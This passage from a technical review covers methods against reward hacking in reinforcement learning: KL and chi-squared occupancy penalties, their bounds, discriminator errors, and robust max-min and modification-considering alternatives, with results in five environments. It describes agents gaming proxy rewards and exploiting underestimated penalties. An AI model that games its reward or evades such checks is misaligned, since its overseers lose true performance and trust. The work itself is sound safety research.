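1. Run the agent and the reference policy, and record the same number of trajectories from each.
2. Train a classifier, called the discriminator, to tell the agent's state-action pairs from the reference's. Its score $\hat d(s,a)$ estimates the log-ratio $\ln(\mu/\mu_0)$.
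3. Average $e^{\hat d}-1$ over the agent's pairs to get an estimate $\hat\chi^2$ of the chi-squared divergence.
4. Subtract a penalty from the reward of each pair, according to its score.
5. Update the policy on the adjusted rewards with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm (PPO).

The adjusted reward is

$$\tilde R-\lambda\,\hat d\quad\text{for KL},\qquad \tilde R-\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\hat\chi^2}}\big(e^{\hat d}-1\big)\quad\text{for chi-squared}.$$

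Up to a constant, these formulas give the change in the penalty when the agent spends slightly more time in a pair. The chi-squared version divides by $\sqrt{\hat\chi^2}$ because it penalizes the square root of the divergence.

For example, suppose an agent spends 10 per cent of its time in a state where the reference spends 0.1 per cent, and otherwise behaves like the reference. The ratio in that state is 100 and the chi-squared divergence is 9.8. The penalty for each step there is $4.6\lambda$ with KL and about $32\lambda$ with chi-squared. Steps in other states earn a small bonus, because the agent spends less time there than the reference does.

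To keep training stable, Laidlaw and colleagues had to limit the size of the term added to the reward, since numerical errors otherwise stopped the runs. They also had to drop the top and bottom 1 per cent of values when estimating the chi-squared divergence. The estimate, $\hat\chi^2$, can then leave out a state where the agent spends half a per cent of its time, however rare that state is in the reference, though the agent still gets a penalty for visiting it. Because $\hat\chi^2$ is in the denominator, an estimate that is too low makes every penalty larger.

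The limit on the added term is more worrying for safety, because it makes the penalty finite for a state that the reference never visits. In the pandemic simulation described below, the limit was 0.1, while the standard deviation of the designer's reward was 0.08. Making the limit ten times larger or smaller had little effect on the results in all four environments where this was tried.

### What the exact penalty guarantees

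Laidlaw and colleagues call $\tilde R$ a proxy for the true reward $R$ if the two have a positive correlation $r$ over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. An agent hacks the proxy if it optimizes $\tilde R$ and gets less true reward than the reference policy.

Let $J(\pi,R)$ be the average reward of policy $\pi$ under its occupancy measure, and let $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference. Their Theorem 5.1 is

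$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu\,\|\,\mu_0)}\right).$$

It holds only if the reference visits every state-action pair that the agent visits. On pairs the reference never visits, the correlation does not constrain the true reward, which could be arbitrarily bad.

The proof splits the proxy, measured in standard deviations, into $r$ times the true reward and a remainder with variance $1-r^2$ under the reference. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, moving from $\mu_0$ to $\mu$ can change the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. This limits how much the remainder can add to the proxy reward, and any gain beyond that limit has to come from true reward.

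Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the agent raises the proxy by two standard deviations. If the chi-squared divergence is 6.25, the true reward rises by at least 0.625 standard deviations. If the divergence is 100, the theorem guarantees only that the true reward doesn't fall by more than five standard deviations.

The theorem suggests a penalty weight of $\lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$. With that weight and an exact penalty, a policy that scores at least as well as the reference on the penalized objective can't have hacked the proxy, though it may not have improved anything. For every $r$ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy beats the reference on both rewards but no policy makes the bound positive. The designer also has to guess $r$, because computing it would require the true reward.

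### Linear and exponential prices

KL divergence is the average of the log-ratio $d$ over the agent's states, whereas chi-squared divergence is the average of $e^d-1$. The penalty for an unusual state therefore grows linearly with the log-ratio under KL and exponentially under chi-squared, and so does the effect of an error in the score.

| True log-ratio | KL price | Chi-squared price | Chi-squared price if the score is 2 nats too low |
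|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 147 | 19 |
| 10 | 10 | 22,000 | 3,000 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 6.6 × 10⁷ |

An estimated log ratio that is 2 nats too low reduces the KL penalty by 2 nats and the chi-squared penalty by at least 86 per cent. Random errors also don't cancel under chi-squared. If they are normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 nats, the average KL penalty is still right, but the estimated ratios are on average 7.4 times too high.

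A chi-squared penalty deters an agent better than a KL penalty when the classifier's scores level off. Across a density chasm, a classifier may give a score of 20 where the true log-ratio is 200. The KL penalty is then a tenth of what it should be. The chi-squared penalty is wrong by a far larger factor, but at about e^20, or half a billion, it is still enough to stop almost any agent, unless the designer has capped it.

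The KL penalty's linearity also explains Kwa and colleagues' result that the penalty can fail when the reward's error is heavy-tailed. Suppose that an error above $t$ has probability $t^{-3}$ under the reference, and that an agent causes such errors in 1 per cent of its outcomes.

| Error above | Reference probability | Extra expected reward, at least about | KL, nats | Square root of chi-squared |
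|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻¹² | 100 | 0.22 | 10⁴ |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10,000 | 0.36 | 10⁷ |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻²⁴ | 1 million | 0.50 | 10¹⁰ |

The reward grows in proportion to $t$, but the KL divergence grows only in proportion to $\log t$, so for any penalty weight $\lambda$, the reward from exploiting a large enough error exceeds the penalty. If the chance of an error above $t$ were $e^{-t}$, the KL divergence would also grow in proportion to $t$, and a large enough $\lambda$ would make the penalty exceed the reward.

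The chi-squared penalty grows faster than the reward in this example. By the same Cauchy-Schwarz argument, the agent can gain at most $\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{\chi^2}$. This bound requires the reward to have finite variance under the reference. If the chance of an error above $t$ fell only as $t^{-1.5}$, the variance would be infinite, and an agent could again gain unlimited reward within a fixed chi-squared limit.

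### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments where optimizing the proxy alone leads to hacking:

- **Traffic.** The agent controls some of the cars merging onto a motorway. The proxy rewards average speed and the true reward penalizes commuting time. Without a penalty, a car stops on the slip road and blocks everyone behind it, so that the motorway traffic moves freely. The reference imitates a standard model of human driving.
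- **Pandemic.** The agent sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out their political cost. The reference imitates a mixture of real governments' strategies and hand-written ones.
- **Glucose.** The agent gives insulin to a simulated diabetic patient. The proxy emphasizes the cost of insulin instead of the patient's health. The reference imitates a tuned medical controller.
- **Language model.** A small reward model serves as the proxy and a much larger one as the true reward. The reference is the model before reinforcement learning.
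- **Gridworld.** A robot waters tomatoes, but standing in a sprinkler makes all of them look watered. The reference is a policy trained on the true reward, with 10 per cent random actions added.

The table gives the median and standard deviation of the true reward over five random seeds, using the best weight for each type of penalty. Higher rewards are better. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

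| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.4 ± 3.5 | −29.6 ± 6.9 | −599.0 ± 1.6 | 9.16 ± 0.80 | 2.35 ± 0.14 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Action KL | −1.33 ± 0.05 | −12.20 ± 0.06 | −73.4 ± 8.3 | 16.81 ± 0.27 | 6.33 ± 0.11 |
| Action chi-squared | −1.29 ± 0.10 | −12.29 ± 0.05 | −74.8 ± 11.8 | 16.94 ± 0.07 | 6.24 ± 0.09 |
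| State KL | −1.34 ± 22.6 | −10.24 ± 0.54 | −58.4 ± 3.4 | – | 7.07 ± 0.11 |
| State chi-squared | −2.18 ± 0.38 | −10.68 ± 0.15 | −54.7 ± 1.0 | – | 9.07 ± 0.06 |
| State-action KL | −1.25 ± 0.06 | −11.73 ± 0.19 | −48.9 ± 0.5 | – | 6.86 ± 0.17 |
| State-action chi-squared | −1.15 ± 0.05 | −11.17 ± 0.17 | −47.6 ± 0.6 | – | 9.17 ± 0.11 |
| True reward | −0.93 ± 0.11 | −2.65 ± 0.83 | −43.4 ± 0.8 | – | 8.54 ± 0.12 |

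Action-level penalties prevented the worst reward hacking in every environment, but in the pandemic and glucose simulations they did no better than the reference. In the traffic and glucose simulations, the best occupancy penalty closed about 85 per cent of the gap between the reference and an agent trained on the true reward, but in the pandemic simulation it closed only about a fifth. Chi-squared penalties usually did at least as well as KL penalties.

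For safety, failed runs matter more than the median score. In traffic, the KL penalty on states has a good median but a standard deviation of 22.6 across five runs. Four good runs and one at about −58, which is what an agent scores with no penalty, would produce that spread, so one of the five runs probably hacked the proxy completely. With the state-action chi-squared penalty at half its best weight, the median was still −1.35, but the spread suggests that two of the five runs hacked the proxy.

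The language-model column is a weaker test of KL against chi-squared than it appears. Action and occupancy penalties are equivalent in that setting, so Laidlaw and colleagues needed no discriminator and added estimates of the divergence directly to the loss. For KL they used Schulman's $k_3$, which, when used in a loss, penalizes KL(Q‖P) and so hardly responds to novelty. Their chi-squared loss did penalize novelty, because its gradient is, on average, half the gradient of the intended divergence plus the gradient of KL(Q‖P). In comparisons against the reference, judged by GPT-4o-mini, one of the five models trained with the KL loss won only 12 per cent, while the worst chi-squared model won 52 per cent.

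All these results use the weight that gave the best true reward, which a designer couldn't measure in practice. For glucose with the state-action chi-squared penalty, the choice of weight made a large difference.

| Weight, as a multiple of $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ | True reward, thousands |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | −164 ± 4 |
| 0.05 | −93 ± 9 |
| 0.1 | −55 ± 1 |
| 0.2 | −48 ± 1 |
| 0.5 | −51 ± 2 |
| 1 | −113 ± 33 |

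The last row conflicts with the theorem's prediction for an exact penalty. At a weight of one standard deviation, no policy can beat the reference on the penalized objective, so perfect optimization would give a true reward of at least −73. The agents started training as copies of the reference but ended far below it. The discriminator can't be the only cause, because agents trained with the strongest action-level KL penalty, which needs no discriminator, also ended below the reference, at −89, though agents trained with the occupancy penalty did considerably worse.

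### Estimating while the agent learns

Most tests of density-ratio estimators use two fixed distributions, but in a training loop $P$ changes every time the policy does. If an update doubles the time an agent spends in some state, the old score for that state is 0.7 nats too low, and the chi-squared ratio is half what it should be. The order of the policy and discriminator updates also matters. When Laidlaw and colleagues updated the policy first in the pandemic simulation, the true reward fell from −10.7 to −11.5 and the spread between seeds more than doubled.

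The agent also selects for errors in the estimate. Suppose it can choose among 1,000 behaviours with the same proxy reward and the same true log-ratio, and the estimates of that log-ratio have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 nat. The estimates are right on average, but the lowest is about 3.2 nats too low. Under chi-squared, which uses the ratio itself, the estimated ratio for that behaviour is about 25 times too low. With a million behaviours, the error grows to 4.9 nats, or a factor of about 130.

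Retraining partly corrects scores that are too low. Once the agent adopts a behaviour with such a score, the next batch contains many examples of it from the agent and few from the reference, so its score should rise. The agent may then move on to another behaviour whose score is too low. Retraining never corrects the score of a disaster too rare to appear in the agent's batches.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) examined how well the discriminator learns in practice. With the original ORPO code, the discriminator's loss in the traffic simulation stayed near 1.4 throughout training. A discriminator that gives every pair a score of zero has a loss of $2\ln2$, or about 1.39, so this one had apparently learned almost nothing.

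Liu and colleagues found that ORPO's agents visited some state-action pairs that the reference never did. This suggests that the discriminator's loss was not near 1.39 merely because the agents stayed so close to the reference that there was little to learn. When they trained the discriminator much longer, with 200 passes over each batch, its loss fell from 1.4 to below 0.2 within a round. ORPO agents trained on this schedule spent much less time in pairs the reference never visited.

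ORPO may have worked despite a weak discriminator because it divides by $\sqrt{\hat\chi^2}$. If the scores are small and each is half its correct value, $\hat\chi^2$ also halves, so the penalty falls by only about 30 per cent.

However, a lower loss doesn't make the scores accurate. At a loss of 0.2, the discriminator separates the two sets of samples almost perfectly. This is what happens in a density chasm, where the size of the scores depends on when training stops. The discriminator may also memorize individual samples over 200 passes through the same batch. Longer training probably helped because it raised the penalty for unfamiliar states, whether or not the new penalty was correct.

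In the glucose and pandemic simulations, longer training hardly reduced the loss, so Liu and colleagues stopped after 20 and 15 passes, respectively. In these simulations, they found no pairs that the reference had never visited, and the discriminator's outputs stayed small for every policy. They couldn't tell whether the discriminator was still undertrained or was unable to recognize rare events. Laidlaw and colleagues had found that scores agreed well with exact log-ratios for states in the glucose simulation, but they checked this for one trained policy over its main range of glucose levels, not for rare events.

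### Planning for the worst correlated reward

Liu and colleagues also changed the objective. Instead of trusting one proxy, their agent maximizes its reward under the worst reward function that has correlation $r$ with the proxy under the reference. This max-min problem has a closed-form solution. If the proxy and the possible true rewards all have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference, the agent maximizes

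$$r\,\mathbb E_{\mu}[\tilde R]-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu\,\|\,\mu_0)-\mathbb E_{\mu}[\tilde R]^2}.$$

The worst reward function, after allowing for the proxy, gives a state-action pair less reward the more the agent visits it relative to the reference. It can give arbitrarily low reward to pairs the reference never visits.

This expression is also a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, tighter than the one in Theorem 5.1. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of two standard deviations, the guaranteed improvement at a chi-squared divergence of 6.25 rises from 0.625 to 0.7. At a divergence of 100, the largest possible loss shrinks from 5 to 4.3. The bound still assumes that the true reward has the stated correlation and that the agent reaches only state-action pairs that the reference also reaches.

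Liu and colleagues trained agents in the same five environments with five seeds each. They tried several values of $r$ and kept the one with the best worst-case reward, a choice that doesn't require knowing the true reward. The chosen values were 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for glucose, and 0.4 for both the gridworld and the language model. In traffic, the pandemic, glucose and the language model, the max-min agents had better worst-case rewards than ORPO, and their true rewards were competitive. For traffic and the pandemic, Liu and colleagues also sampled 1,000 possible reward functions at each of several correlations. The max-min agents had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations.

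We would expect agents trained to maximize worst-case reward to do better on it, so the comparison on true reward is more informative. The worst-case figures also leave out trajectories that visit pairs the reference never visits, and neither theorem gives any protection for these trajectories. Liu and colleagues report the time spent in such pairs separately.

A variant of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance between cars, and looks for the worst weights. These weights show the designer which features an agent could exploit. The variant did best when the worst-case reward used the features it had trained with, but did worse when the evaluation used other features.

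Liu and colleagues also bound the error in the estimated ratio $\hat w$. Under assumptions that let a finite set of functions stand in for all the ratios the discriminator could represent, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb E_{\mu_0}\Big[\Big|\hat w-\frac{\mu}{\mu_0}\Big|\Big]\;\le\;C\left(\gamma'+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{n}}\right)^{1/2},$$

where $n$ is the number of samples and $C$, $M$ and $\gamma'$ are constants. If $\gamma'$ is negligible, the error shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$, so making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many samples.

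This average gives little weight to rare behaviour. If an agent spends 1 per cent of its time in a state and the discriminator gives that state a ratio of zero, this adds only 0.01 to the error, however rare the state is in the reference world. If the constants were one, reducing the error to 0.01 would take about a hundred million samples. Even then, the true chi-squared divergence could be very large while the estimate was close to zero.

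### When no penalty weight works

Even an exact penalty may be unable to separate good behaviour from hacking. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a test of this in four gridworlds. For each world, the researchers trained a safe policy in a version without the exploit, a hacking policy on the observed reward and a good policy on the true reward. With the safe policy as the reference, they checked whether any penalty weight ranks the good policy above the other two.

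Suppose the good policy earns 10 more observed reward than the safe one at a divergence of 5, and the hacking policy earns 40 more than the safe one at a divergence of 10. The good policy beats the safe one only if the weight $\lambda$ is below 2, and it beats the hacking policy only if $\lambda$ is above 6, so no weight works. In general, when hacking diverges further from the reference, a suitable weight exists only if the good policy earns more observed reward per unit of divergence than the hacking policy. If the hacking policy is at least as close to the reference and earns more observed reward, no weight works.

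The table gives the percentage of ten seeds for which a suitable weight exists. Opryshko and colleagues added randomness to the trained policies in two ways. The soft policies choose actions with probabilities that rise with their estimated value. The greedy policies choose at random 5 per cent of the time and otherwise take the best action.

| Policies and divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
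|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, square root of chi-squared | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft, KL | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy, square root of chi-squared | 60 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Greedy, KL | 40 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In Rocks and Diamonds, no penalty weight worked for any seed. A switch in that world makes each rock worth 10 points in the observed reward, while a diamond is worth one, so the hacking policy can earn far more than the good policy.

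The test compares three fixed policies and doesn't train an agent with the penalty. A trained agent could learn a fourth policy that improves on the safe one without hacking, even if it falls short of the best. The choice of reference also matters. Laidlaw and colleagues successfully trained an agent in another version of the tomato world, but their reference was a slightly randomized policy trained on the true reward.

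### The need for a capable reference

A chi-squared limit is useful mainly when the reference is already good at the task. If the chi-squared divergence is at most $C$, an outcome with probability $q$ under the reference has probability at most $\sqrt{(1+C)\,q}$ under the agent. With a limit of 10, an outcome with a reference probability of one in a million can have a probability of at most 0.3 per cent under the agent. The same limit keeps the KL divergence below 2.4 nats, but a KL limit of 2.4 nats alone would allow the same outcome a probability of about 21 per cent.

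This strongly protects against harmful outcomes such as a flood, but it also seriously hinders useful ones such as a new medicine. Producing the medicine with probability 0.9 requires a chi-squared divergence of about 810,000. With a correlation of 0.8 and the weight that Theorem 5.1 suggests, the penalty would be about 540 standard deviations of the proxy reward. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a nearly optimal reference leads to a nearly optimal agent, as long as the penalized proxy reward doesn't fall. They also point out that if every improvement requires a state-action pair the reference never visits, no policy can raise the bound while satisfying the theorem's condition.

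Most references in the experiments were competent, such as a model of human driving and a tuned insulin controller. Even so, in the pandemic simulation an agent trained on the true reward scored −2.65, while the best penalized agent scored −10.24. The experiments don't show how much of that gap comes from the penalty and how much from the proxy's omission of political costs.

Opryshko and colleagues avoid using a safe policy as a reference. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, their method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with that experience and one without. It scores both copies by the agent's current estimate of future reward and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. In the four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, the resulting agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. On the robot tasks, training took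 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

The method needs initial data without any hacking. In the box-moving gridworld, agents that started without such data hacked as much as ordinary agents. For the robots, random behaviour rarely triggered the exploit, so it provided clean data. For the gridworlds, the data came from copies of each world with the exploit removed, so someone had to know what the exploit was.
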